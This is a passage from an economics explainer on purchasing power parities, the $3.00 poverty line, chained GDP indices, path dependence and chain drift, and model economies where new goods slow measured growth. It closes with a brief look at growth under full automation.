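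Pricing whatever people usually buy causes the opposite error. If collectors match a flimsy shirt in a poor country with a good one in a rich country, prices in the poor country look too low and its people look richer than they are. Critics said that earlier rounds of the ICP had done this, which is why the descriptions became so strict. European statisticians also mark which items are typical of their country and give the others less weight. The ICP tried to extend this to other regions in 2005 but dropped the attempt because many countries marked everything as typical.

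Public services have no market prices. Earlier rounds of the ICP compared civil servants' pay instead and assumed that workers in the same occupation were equally productive everywhere. But government health workers in Hong Kong earned 120 times as much as those in Laos, so the assumption implied that Laotians received far more public health care than their much richer neighbours. In 2005 the ICP began to adjust for productivity in Asia and Africa. With that change and the new price data, the World Bank's figure for Chinese GDP per head in 2005 fell from $6,757 to $4,088, and India's from $3,452 to $2,222. Part of China's drop may have been a mistake, because China had collected prices only in 11 cities and the areas around them. Deaton and Heston estimate that allowing for lower rural prices would raise Chinese GDP by about 10 percent.

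### Each country looks richer at the other's prices

Perfect price data would still leave the choice between two sets of prices. Suppose that an average person consumes the following in a year:

| | Haircuts | Price of a haircut | Shirts | Price of a shirt | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 10 | $20 | 10 | $20 | $400 |
| Poor country | 10 | 1 peso | 1 | 10 pesos | 20 pesos |

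At the rich country's prices, the poor country's basket is worth $220, or 55 percent of the value of the rich country's. At the poor country's prices, the rich country's basket is worth 110 pesos, and the poor country has 18 percent as much. Each country looks richer at the other's prices. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. It arises because people buy a lot of whatever is cheap where they live, and those purchases count for more at foreign prices.

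Dividing 55 by 18 gives about 3, which is also the ratio of the Laspeyres to the Paasche price index for this pair. Deaton and Heston calculated the same ratio from the 2005 data for the United States and other countries:

| Country compared with the United States | Laspeyres index divided by Paasche index |
|---|---|
| Canada | 1.06 |
| United Kingdom | 1.10 |
| India | 1.61 |
| China | 1.66 |
| Nigeria | 1.78 |
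| Burundi | 3.06 |
| Chad | 4.03 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 5.11 |
| Tajikistan | 9.62 |

The very low pay of public employees explains part of the Tajik figure, but Deaton and Heston doubt that the data support any comparison when the two indices are this far apart. Their PPPs for Tajikistan range from 0.30 to 0.74 somoni per dollar depending on the method, so the country's economy is two and a half times as large under one method as under another. The ratio is only 1.06 for Chad and Nigeria, which is an argument for linking countries through a chain of similar pairs.

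To compare all countries in a single table, statisticians often value everything at average world prices. In the best-known method, Geary–Khamis, countries that consume more of a good have more influence on its average price. These average prices resemble those of a fairly rich country such as Italy or Hungary. They put a high value on the haircuts and domestic service that are cheap in poor countries, and so understate world poverty. The main alternative averages all the indirect comparisons between two countries through third countries, so the PPP between India and the United States depends partly on prices in Peru.

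### Why no method is fully satisfactory

Van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, proved that compromises of this kind are unavoidable. He set four conditions for a method that ranks countries by how much they consume:

- A small enough change in the data does not reverse the order of two countries when one is ahead.
- Prices matter, so quantities alone do not settle every ranking.
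- A country that consumes more of every good than another ranks above it.
- The order of two countries does not depend on prices or quantities in a third.

With at least two goods and three countries, no method meets all four conditions. The proof starts from the last condition, that third countries are irrelevant. This in effect requires the method to grade every country on one common scale, using only that country's own prices and quantities. If prices matter, some two countries with the same quantities but different prices will have different grades. If the lower-graded country then consumes slightly more of every good, its grade hardly changes, so it still ranks lower even though it consumes more of every good than the other country.

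Every existing method breaks at least one condition. Comparing GDP at market exchange rates can rank a country below another that consumes less of everything. Valuing all countries at one permanent list of prices ignores the actual prices, and under the Geary–Khamis method the order of two countries can depend on a third. The Fisher index meets all four conditions when there are only two countries, but with three it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Van Veelen adds that the theorem also applies to years, so there is no perfect way to rank 1800, 1900 and 2000 either.

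The economists Steve Dowrick and John Quiggin had already extended the Fisher index to many countries in 1997, keeping many of its good properties. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) discusses the apparent conflict between this index and the theorem. The theorem covers every possible combination of prices and quantities, whereas the 1997 index applies only when a single set of homothetic tastes could explain what all the countries buy.

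### Whose tastes count

That requirement matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose that people in the north of a country each consume 10 units of food and 2 festivals a year (bundle X), while people in the south consume 4 units of food and 6 festivals (bundle Y). With F for food and S for festivals, two sets of tastes rank the bundles as follows:

| Satisfaction | Bundle X | Bundle Y | Result |
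|---|---|---|---|
| F^0.8 × S^0.2 | 7.25 | 4.34 | X ahead 1.67-fold |
| F^0.2 × S^0.8 | 2.76 | 5.53 | Y ahead 2.0-fold |

Both sets of tastes are homothetic, so each gives a consistent quantity index. If northerners have the first set and southerners the second, each group is better off than the other by its own standards, and no further data on prices or quantities can show which region is richer.

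The gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices need not reveal this disagreement. Suppose that a festival costs as much as two units of food in both regions. X is worth 14 units of food and Y is worth 16 at either region's prices, so the two indices agree exactly that the south consumes 14 percent more. But northerners spend five-sevenths of their budget on food, and southerners spend a quarter. With those shares as the exponents, X is 1.4 times as good as Y by northern tastes, and Y is 1.8 times as good as X by southern tastes. Close agreement between the indices is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The example is plausible, since Deaton and Heston point out that people in North and South India eat very different food although relative prices differ only modestly. Perhaps prices once differed more, and the habits have lasted.

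Tastes also change over time. In 1968 the economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell argued that when a person's tastes have changed, comparing her satisfaction now with her satisfaction before has no clear meaning. They argued that a cost-of-living index should instead hold one set of tastes fixed, preferably today's, and measure what income at the old prices would be worth as much to her as her present income. If she has moved from northern tastes and bundle X to southern tastes and bundle Y, her standard of living has doubled when judged by her present tastes but fallen 40 percent when judged by her former ones.

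Under this approach, the Paasche price index is still a lower limit on the index that Fisher and Shell wanted, but the Laspeyres index is no longer an upper limit, because someone with different tastes chose the old basket.

Amartya Sen made a related distinction in a 1979 survey of real income comparisons, between how two situations rank under a given set of tastes and whether the people in one country are in fact better off than the people in another. Prices and quantities bear on the first question. Knowing that northerners prefer X and southerners prefer Y doesn't tell us which group is better off.

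Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007) proved in *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?* that rules which ignore people's tastes for goods they can't get run into impossibility results of their own. Ignoring these tastes might seem to avoid some of the earlier problems, since what a Thai labourer would think of teff hardly seems relevant to his standard of living. They avoid the impossibility results by restricting the tastes, the situations to compare, or the cases in which the rule must ignore missing goods.

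Deaton and Heston decline to assume that everyone shares the same tastes. They treat PPPs as statistical averages of prices, not measures of the cost of reaching a given level of welfare. They admit that this leaves it unclear what the numbers mean for welfare, and say they don't know how to do better.

### The $3.00 poverty line

Governments and aid agencies use PPPs to count the world's poor, even though this problem is unsolved. In June 2025 the World Bank adopted the 2021 PPPs and raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raises the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million.

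The line is meant to reflect what the poorest countries themselves regard as poverty. The World Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries at the new PPPs and took the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04, rounded to $3.00. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the causes of the increase:

| Change | Poverty line per day |
|---|---|
| Old line, in 2017 prices | $2.15 |
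| After American inflation to 2021 | $2.38 |
| After the new PPPs as well | $2.46 |
| After the new national poverty lines as well | $3.00 |

The PPPs account for only 8 of the 62 cents added beyond inflation, and nearly all the rest comes from the national poverty lines. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that many poor countries have introduced more thorough household surveys. These pick up consumption that the old questionnaires missed, and governments have raised their poverty lines to match. According to the World Bank, most of the improved surveys behind the new line were in West Africa.

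The revisions raised the estimated number of poor people in 2024 from 692 million to 817 million. Our World in Data calculates that the new income data would have lowered the count to about 540 million if the poverty line had risen only with inflation. Raising the line to $3.00 instead added about 280 million people. The drop of about 150 million from the new data reflects both new PPPs and new surveys, especially India's, so these figures don't show how much the PPPs alone changed the count. The new PPPs did make living costs in low-income countries look lower, which raised measured purchasing power there by an average of about 9 percent.

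The new line is defensible for countries whose surveys improved, because their measured consumption rose along with it. It is harder to defend for a poor country that still uses a short questionnaire, where people must now reach a higher line even though their recorded consumption hasn't risen. The median is also awkward because it falls between two clusters of national lines, around $2.00 and $3.40, although Foster and colleagues got similar results with other ways of averaging the lines.

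The revision also raised the extreme poverty rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points and the rate for 2022 by 1.5, so the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 to 1.5 billion. The World Bank attributes this mainly to East Asia, especially China. More changes are likely in 2027, when the ICP plans to publish PPPs for 2024 and revised ones for 2021.

### Adding leisure, long life and equality

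PPPs help to compare what people consume, but a standard of living also includes free time and years of life. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) describes GDP growth as a rough proxy for living standards and reviews decades of attempts to supplement it. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines income with health and education. Whoever builds such an index has to choose how much weight to give each component.

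The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow derived weights from an explicit set of tastes in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagine a person who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. In a simple version of their model, her expected satisfaction from a year of life is

u + ln(c) + v(ℓ) − σ²/2

where c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure time ℓ, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, a measure of inequality. The constant u determines how much an extra year of life is worth. Multiplying by life expectancy gives the value of a whole life. Jones and Klenow then ask by what factor they would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make her indifferent between living there and living in another country.

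In 2005 French GDP per head was 67 percent of the American level, and consumption per head was about 60 percent. But life expectancy was about 80 years in France and 77 in the United States. Averaged over the whole population, the French worked 535 hours a year and Americans 877. Consumption was more equal in France, with a σ of 0.42 compared with 0.54. By the formula, a person who didn't know where she would fall in the distribution would give up about 14 percent of average consumption in the United States to be sure of getting the rest, but only 8 percent in France. Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add roughly 10 percentage points, which brings France to 92 percent of the American level.

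Jones and Klenow compare situations by applying one set of tastes to everyone, a kind of comparison that Sen thought prices and quantities could help to make. They choose the values of leisure and of life to fit American evidence. The French may value free time more than Americans do, or they may work less because of high taxes. The formula also values an hour without work the same for someone on holiday as for someone who can't find a job.

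### Where the rankings agree

Despite these problems, broad rankings usually stay the same when the method changes. American GDP per head in 2005 was about $42,000, which was 12 times India's before the ICP's revision and 19 times India's after it, so the size of the gap was uncertain but America was clearly richer. Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in most detail, their welfare measure and income per head have a correlation of 0.98, though the two typically differ by about 35 percent for a given country. Inequality between countries, measured by a Gini coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, is between 0.53 and 0.58 under the four sets of PPPs that Deaton and Heston tried.

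The rankings agree because people in rich countries tend to have more of almost everything. They eat better, have larger homes and more phones, and live longer, so they come out ahead under nearly any set of tastes. This isn't true of bundles X and Y, since each has more of one good and less of the other. France and the United States are a milder case of this. Doubling the value of leisure in Jones and Klenow's formula would bring the two countries roughly level.

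## Chained GDP and the route from one economy to another

Statisticians can compare very different countries, such as Chad and the United States, through a chain of similar pairs. The same method suits comparisons over time, because almost every year resembles the one before it. If output grows by 3 percent in one year, 2 percent in the next and 4 percent in the third, statisticians calculate chained growth by multiplying 1.03 by 1.02 by 1.04, which gives a total of 9.3 percent. Each link uses only the prices of its own two years, so nobody has to value 2020 phones at 1950 prices.

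### Why the United States gave up fixed prices

Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This worked tolerably while relative prices were fairly stable. In the mid-1980s the BEA began using hedonic price indices for computers, which showed prices falling steeply. *Chain-weighting* (Steindel 1995) reports that the price of office and computing machinery fell by an average of 11 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, while the quantity that businesses bought grew by almost 21 percent a year.

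Old prices give computers the weight they had when they were rare and expensive, so measured growth depends on the base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 with four different base years:

| Base year for prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The last figure is arithmetically correct, because the extra computing power Americans bought in 1998 would have cost a vast sum at 1970 prices. But as Whelan points out, they would never have bought so much if the price had not fallen.

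The BEA used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every few years, which lowered estimates of recent growth and revised the figures for earlier years. Moving from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered estimated average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points. When BEA officials announced the switch to chaining in July 1995, their examples included a quarter in which output rose at fixed prices but fell on the chained measure.

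Steindel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, illustrated the problem with an economy that makes potato chips and computers:

| | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of chips | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| Price of a bag | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Computers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Price of a computer | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

From 1977 to 1992, output grows by 253 percent at 1977 prices and by 53 percent at 1992 prices. Chaining three five-year Fisher comparisons gives 107 percent, while a direct Fisher comparison gives 133 percent. The results differ because the Fisher index fails the circularity test, which requires chained and direct comparisons to agree. The table doesn't show which result is closer to the truth.

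Since 1996 the BEA has calculated each period's growth with the Fisher formula and multiplied the results together. Growth rates no longer depend on a base year, and they change only when better data arrive. European Union countries also chain their GDP, but with Laspeyres links (Oulton, 2007, *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*). Some American critics complained that the new method would reduce reported growth just as computers were transforming the economy. Steindel replied that updating the base year to 1992 would have reduced it too.

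The main drawback of chaining is that the parts of GDP no longer add up to the whole. To publish a level of real GDP, the BEA takes the money value of output in one year and extends it forwards and backwards with the chained growth rates. The result is in "chained dollars", which are easy to misuse. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output, in 1992 dollars, from chained GDP lowers growth in 1996–98 from 3.8 to 2.1 percent a year, as if computers had produced nearly half of that growth. The subtraction removes too much because it values computers at their high 1992 prices, while chained GDP includes their growth at the much lower prices of the late 1990s.

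In 1997 BEA staff warned about "conceptual and empirical problems" with using chained dollars far from the base period. Chained GDP is calculated by compounding yearly growth rates, not by valuing all goods at a single set of prices. It can rise tenfold over a century without people having ten times as much of anything.

### Growth at a single moment

The San Francisco Fed (2002) gives an even simpler example, in which the number of computers grows by 10 percent a year, the number of oranges stays the same, and people always spend half their income on each. At fixed prices, growth in total output rises towards 10 percent a year, because oranges become a tiny share of the total. A chained index grows by about 5 percent every year, because computers always account for half of spending.

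In the 1920s the French economist François Divisia worked out what happens as the links become infinitely short. At any moment,

growth of output = s₁ × growth of q₁ + s₂ × growth of q₂ + …

where each q is the quantity of a good and each s is its share of spending at that moment. In logarithms, this is d ln Q = Σ s d ln q. A Fisher index with short links comes very close to this Divisia index when prices and quantities change smoothly.

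In the bread-and-phones economy, the square-root household always spends half its budget on phones. When the number of phones rises 20-fold and the number of loaves stays the same, the logarithm of the index rises by half of ln 20, so the index rises by a factor of √20, or 4.47, the same as the Fisher index. The number of steps doesn't change this result, because the share is always one half. Most real shares change as people become richer, and then the route can matter a great deal.

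### A round trip that adds 22 percent

The following illustration uses two invented goods, A and B, each starting at a quantity of 1. B's share of spending is

0.3 + 0.1 × ln A + 0.1 × ln B

and the rest goes on A. People with more of either good therefore spend a larger share on B, so A resembles food and B resembles a luxury. Now raise A to 2.718, whose natural logarithm is 1, then raise B to 2.718, then return A to 1, and finally return B to 1.

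| Step | B's share of spending | Change in the log of the index | Index after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rises to 2.718 | 30% → 40% | +0.65 | 1.92 |
| B rises to 2.718 | 40% → 50% | +0.45 | 3.00 |
| A returns to 1 | 50% → 40% | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| B returns to 1 | 40% → 30% | −0.35 | 1.22 |

Every quantity is back where it began, but the index has risen by 22 percent. A increases while its share averages 65 percent and decreases while its share averages 55 percent, so the gain counts for more than the equal loss. The same is true of B, whose share averages 45 percent during its increase and 35 percent during its decrease. With constant shares of 70 and 30 percent, the four changes would be +0.7, +0.3, −0.7 and −0.3, which sum to zero. Going through the same steps in reverse lowers the index by 18 percent, and anyone rewarded for raising the index could keep repeating them in the original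 order.

The chained index already depends on the route halfway round. After two steps people have 2.718 times as much of each good, so an index with fixed prices would show a 2.718-fold rise whatever the prices were. The chained index shows a 3.00-fold rise if A grew first, a 2.46-fold rise if B did, and a 2.718-fold rise if both grew together.

Charles Hulten worked out in 1973 when an index of this kind is free of path dependence, meaning that only the start and end points affect the result. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, restates the condition. There must be a homothetic function of the quantities whose slope at every point matches the growth rates in the Divisia formula. The function works like height on a hillside, where the climbs and descents of a round trip cancel out whatever path the walker takes.

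With two goods, climbs and descents cancel only if extra B affects A's share in the same way as extra A affects B's share. In the illustration, extra B lowers A's share and extra A raises B's, so the condition fails. Since the two shares always sum to 100 percent, the condition can hold only if extra A raises B's share by exactly as much as extra B lowers it. Increasing both goods in proportion then leaves the shares unchanged, as homothetic tastes require. Engel's law shows that real tastes aren't homothetic.

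The failure is small when the changes are small. If A and B each rose and fell by 10 percent, the same round trip would add less than 0.2 percent to the index. The failure can be very large when an economy changes radically, as it did for the household that needs 100 loaves a year and spends the rest of its budget on phones. The household starts with one phone, when a phone costs as much as 100 loaves, and ends with 20 phones, when a phone costs as much as five loaves.

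Suppose phones become cheap first, while the household can still afford only one, and the household then grows richer and buys 19 more. Phones take up less than 5 percent of its budget when it starts buying more of them, and the chained quantity index rises 1.9-fold. Now suppose the household first becomes rich enough to buy 20 phones at the old price, and phones then become cheap while its income falls just enough to keep it at 20. Phones already take up half its budget when it starts buying more, and the index rises 10.5-fold.

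The starting and final baskets, prices and tastes are the same in both cases. The two results are exactly the Paasche and Laspeyres quantity indices from the direct comparison, so chaining has not narrowed the gap between them. The order of events determines where in that gap the result falls.

Actual history has been less extreme. Oulton used prices and spending for 70 groups of products in Britain to estimate how fast the cost of living rose from 1974 to 2004, holding the standard of living fixed at the level of each year in turn. The 31 estimates ranged from 5.91 percent a year for the 2004 standard to 6.39 percent for the lower 1978 standard, a difference that compounds to about 15 percent over the 30 years. The ordinary chained index rose by 6.21 percent a year, almost exactly the average of the estimates. Over shorter periods, it rose up to 0.45 percentage points a year faster or 0.43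 points slower than the estimate for a particular standard.

These estimates are rough because income and relative prices moved closely together in Britain, which makes it hard to separate their effects on what people bought. For 33 of the 70 product groups, Oulton could not rule out that spending rose in proportion to income. Still, the errors are roughly similar in size to those Jaravel and Lashkari found for the United States. Errors of this size suggest that chaining works reasonably well over a few decades of ordinary growth, but they give little guidance about an economy that changes as much as the one with bread and phones.

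### Special offers and chain drift

How often an index is chained can greatly change the result. The reason for chaining often is that shorter links compare periods that should be more alike. Supermarket scanner data, which record every sale at the checkout, made it possible to test the effect. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, calculated chained indices for 19 categories of supermarket goods from weekly, monthly and quarterly data. Depending on the category, the choice of interval changed the estimated price rise by 0.28 to 29.73 percentage points with the Fisher formula, and by 14.88 to 46,463.71 points with the Laspeyres formula.

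The cause is chain drift, the failure of a chained index to return to its starting value when prices and quantities do. Suppose a shop cuts the price of detergent for one week:

| Week | Price of detergent | Packs sold | Price of milk | Cartons sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 10 | $1 | 20 |
| 2 | $1 | 50 | $1 | 20 |
| 3 | $2 | 2 | $1 | 20 |
| 4 | $2 | 10 | $1 | 20 |

Week 4 is identical to week 1, so a sensible index should show no change between them. The Fisher price index falls by 34 percent in week 2, rises by 37 percent in week 3 and doesn't change in week 4, so it ends almost 10 percent below where it started. Customers stocked up during the sale and needed little detergent the week after, so the price rise gets less weight than the price cut. A chained Laspeyres index ends up 29 percent too high, because it weights the price cut by the 10 packs of week 1 and the price rise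 by the 50 packs of week 2. After twelve such sales, the Fisher index would have fallen by 70 percent and the Laspeyres index would have risen about 20-fold.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* gives the same explanation, citing Ivancic and colleagues and a 2011 paper by the Dutch statisticians Heymerik van der Grient and Jan de Haan. A Fisher index usually drifts downwards, but not always. The economists Robert Feenstra and Matthew Shapiro found that sales made a similar index drift upwards in weekly American data on canned tuna.

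Chain drift and the round trip with A and B are both failures of circularity, but they have different causes. The detergent index can drift even if customers have homothetic tastes, because it treats what they bought in a week as what they used that week. Longer periods reduce the drift because people rarely stockpile for a whole year, which is one reason annual GDP is less exposed to the problem than a weekly price index. Ivancic and colleagues found that monthly data, and sometimes even quarterly data, did not remove the downward drift.

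Their remedy was to adapt a multilateral method, a type that statisticians had developed to compare many countries at once. Diewert and Fox (2017), in *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data*, explain that such a method uses the prices and quantities of many periods together instead of two at a time. One version compares week 1 with week 4 through every available week and averages the results. In the comparison through week 2, the index falls to 0.66 from week 1 to week 2. Because week 4 is the same as week 1, the step from week 2 to week 4 exactly reverses that fall, and the index returns to 1. Every other week gives the same answer, so the average is 1 and there is no drift.

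Several statistical offices, including Australia's, now use multilateral methods for supermarket data. The drawback is that a comparison of January with February depends partly on data from June, much as the PPP between India and the United States depends partly on prices in Peru. Each new month of data also slightly changes the results for earlier months. Since offices rarely revise a published consumer price index, they join each new result to the existing series, which brings back a little of the chaining they were trying to avoid.

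### What one year's growth is worth

Over a short enough period, a chained growth rate still has the clear meaning Durán and Licandro gave it, as an equivalent gain in income. The harder part of their argument concerns future consumption, which people care about but statisticians cannot observe. In the models, the price of a new machine reflects the value of the consumption it will make possible, so adding investment to consumption at current prices takes account of the future without a forecast.

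Durán and Licandro illustrate why this matters with an economy in which machines suddenly start improving faster. People may choose to consume less for a while so they can buy more machines. Consumption then falls even though people are better off. Output growth, which includes the extra machines, shows an improvement.

Counting investment also means that two economies with identical consumption can grow at different rates. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, investment grows by 6 percent, and investment makes up 20 percent of income, output grows by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 percent a year. In a second economy, people have the same tastes and get the same consumer goods every year without anyone investing, so output grows by only 2 percent. Durán and Licandro accept both figures as measures of welfare gains, because each is relative to its own economy's income, and the incomes differ.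 But the figures don't show which economy is better to live in.

They add that faster growth isn't always an improvement. If a government subsidises investment beyond what people would choose, output grows faster from then on, but people are worse off when the policy begins because they must give up too much consumption. National accounts record the faster growth but generally not the initial loss.

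In *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (2019), Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi proved a similar result for the Fisher index over periods of a year or so instead of single moments. Their proof for an economy with both goods and services requires homothetic tastes, and they write that nobody knows whether the result holds for other tastes. In their model, growth measured by the Fisher index slows as people spend more on services whose productivity rises slowly, such as string quartet performances.

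They also show that differences between measures build up over time. From 1947 to 2017, American GDP per hour worked grew by 1.94 percent a year with a Fisher index, 1.67 percent when they converted all output into an equivalent amount of consumer goods, and 2.97 percent when they converted it into investment goods. If the measures start at the same level in 1947, the investment-goods measure is about twice as high as the Fisher index by 2017.

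The larger gap in the argument is the step from growth at one moment to growth over a century. In the round trip with A and B, Durán and Licandro's result can hold at every moment. As each quantity changes, the index grows or shrinks by exactly the percentage of income that people would consider equivalent to the change. Yet people finish with the goods they started with, and the index is 22 percent higher. Multiplying the growth rates treats 1 percent of income as worth the same at every point on the route, which is wrong for people whose tastes aren't homothetic.

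A cost-of-living index with a fixed standard of living avoids this, because it depends only on the prices at the beginning and end. But someone has to choose the standard. Oulton points out that this brings back the base-year problem in a new form, and that economists haven't settled which year's standard is best. The choice hardly matters over one year, but for the household that needs 100 loaves, it determines whether the cost of living rose or fell.

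## Model economies where better lives mean slower measured growth

Chained GDP weights goods by their share of spending, so it depends on how spending shifts as people grow richer. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) describe an economy in which an invention makes everyone better off but, through such a shift, permanently lowers measured growth.

### Food and string quartets

The economy starts with food alone, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. Total satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction from each good. Each good has a ceiling, because a person can enjoy only so many apples, or so many repeats of one performance, in a day. For a quantity c of either good, satisfaction is

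u(c) = ū + (c + k)^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

Here ū is the ceiling on satisfaction, θ is above 1 and sets how quickly people tire of extra units, and k is chosen so that satisfaction is zero when c is zero. If ū is 1 and θ is 2, the formula reduces to c/(1 + c), so one unit gives half the maximum satisfaction and nine units give 90 percent.

The following illustration uses that formula. It assumes that quartets quickly go from nothing to one unit, at a time when there is also one unit of food:

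| Years later | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Satisfaction | Satisfaction without quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 24% | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2.7 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.72 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 17,293 | 7.3 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 1.88 | 1.00 |

Spending shifts because relative prices match what people would give for one more unit of each good, 1/(1 + c)². After 100 years people have so much food that another unit of quartets is worth about 1,280 times as much to them as another unit of food. They have 49 times as many units of food as of quartets, but they spend 26 times as much on quartets as on food. GDP growth is therefore 0.037 × 5 + 0.963 × 1, or 1.1 percent. Economists call this drift of spending towards slowly improving goods Baumol's cost disease.

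People are better off with quartets at every date, because they have just as much food and also have music. GDP is higher at first too, because it rises about 3.5-fold as quartets first become available. But after little more than half a century, it falls permanently below the level it would have reached without quartets. A century after the invention, GDP is 26 times its original level, compared with 132 times without quartets. If the quartets then disappeared, path dependence would leave chained GDP at about 8 percent of its original level, although people would have 132 times as much food as they did originally.

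Better estimates of what new goods are worth at launch wouldn't fix this, because these figures already include that gain in full. The problem also remains if GDP is taken to measure production rather than welfare. In the version Trammell and Jones present, workers can make either good, so an economy with quartets could still produce as much food as one without them. It can produce everything the other economy can and more, yet its GDP eventually becomes smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

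### When every good becomes free in turn

Quartets stay scarce for a long time. Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth never speeds up. The goods have numbers n from zero to infinity, and if xₙ is the quantity of good n, satisfaction is

U = ∫ (1 − e^(−xₙ)) dn

Each good again has a ceiling, here equal to 1. At time t, good n costs n − t per unit if n is greater than t and is free otherwise, so its price falls steadily to zero. Each person always has a budget of ¼.

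People take unlimited amounts of the free goods, which gives them a satisfaction of t. They divide their budget among the goods that still cost something. The price of each of these goods, i = n − t, is also the time until it becomes free. The best division gives the same extra satisfaction for the last penny spent on each good, so e^(−x)/i equals some constant λ, and x = −ln(λi).

The budget determines λ. With λ = 1, people buy −ln i of each good that costs less than 1 and nothing dearer, and their total spending is

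∫₀¹ −i ln i di = ¼

This is exactly the budget, so λ = 1 is correct. Multiplying price by quantity and dividing by the budget gives each good a weight in spending of −4i ln i. As time passes, i falls and people buy more of the good, at a proportional growth rate of −1/(i ln i). Some examples:

| Price, and time until free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
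| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 21.7 | 4 |

GDP growth is the sum of weight times growth over all these goods, and the two always multiply to 4:

∫₀¹ 4 di = 4

GDP therefore grows at a constant rate of 400 percent per unit of time. The size of that number means little because the unit is arbitrary. If the unit is a century, growth is 4 percent a year. The rate stays constant even though the economy's ability to make each good rises faster and faster until it is infinite. Output of a good grows fastest when the good is very new or almost free, and people spend little on it at either stage.

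Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can now open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If invention stopped, people would have nothing newer than the last good to spend their money on. Measured growth would then rise without limit as that good approached the date it becomes free, while satisfaction could never exceed the total number of goods. If invention never stops, satisfaction is t + ½, so it keeps rising.

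### Why past correlations don't rank possible futures

Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity across countries and over time. He uses another invented economy to show that it can still rank possible futures in exactly the wrong order.

In this economy food grows by 5 percent a year, string quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and the nth good by 5/n percent. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. As in the quartet example, spending shifts towards the slowest-growing good, so long-run growth with n goods is 5/n percent. Inventing four goods instead of two makes people better off but cuts long-run growth from 2.5 to 1.25 percent.

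Within each of these futures, higher GDP still goes with better lives. Countries with higher GDP can afford more of whatever goods exist at the time. If bad weather cuts all production by 10 percent every other year, the years with lower GDP are the worse ones. Over centuries, both GDP and the range of goods increase. No amount of data from one history would show that a more inventive one would have had lower GDP.

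The example works only if later goods grow more slowly than earlier ones, and Trammell offers two reasons why greater variety might slow growth. The first is that a fixed number of researchers must divide their efforts among more goods, so each good improves more slowly. Some growth theorists already use this idea to explain why growth hasn't accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen greatly. The second is that producers often learn by producing, and they make little of a new good while it is expensive, so they learn slowly at first.

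Trammell imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two random futures has come about, and thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. He expects the link between GDP and prosperity across possible futures to be weak over any period of about 20 years or more. This is an untested judgement, and testing it would require probabilities for every path technology might take, which he doesn't try to supply.

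### Growth after full automation

Many forecasts treat explosive GDP growth as the natural result of machines that can do all human work. Trammell sets out the usual argument with robots that can make anything, including more robots. If each robot makes A robots' worth of output a year, and people set aside a fraction s of it as new robots, the number of robots and GDP both grow at a rate of sA. For example, if a robot can build two others in a year and a quarter of output goes into new robots, growth is 50 percent a year. Better technology raises A, so growth speeds up until it reaches a physical limit. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests to Trammell that the limit is very high.

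If robots do everything 100 times as fast as people, they could invent in ten years what would take people the next thousand.

He finds both arguments strong but not conclusive. The robot calculation assumes homothetic tastes, but people might shift their spending towards goods made by machines that multiply more slowly, or more quickly. Some research may have to happen one step at a time, however many robots take part. Robots could also change the direction of progress as well as its speed, for instance by adding new goods faster than they improve old ones.

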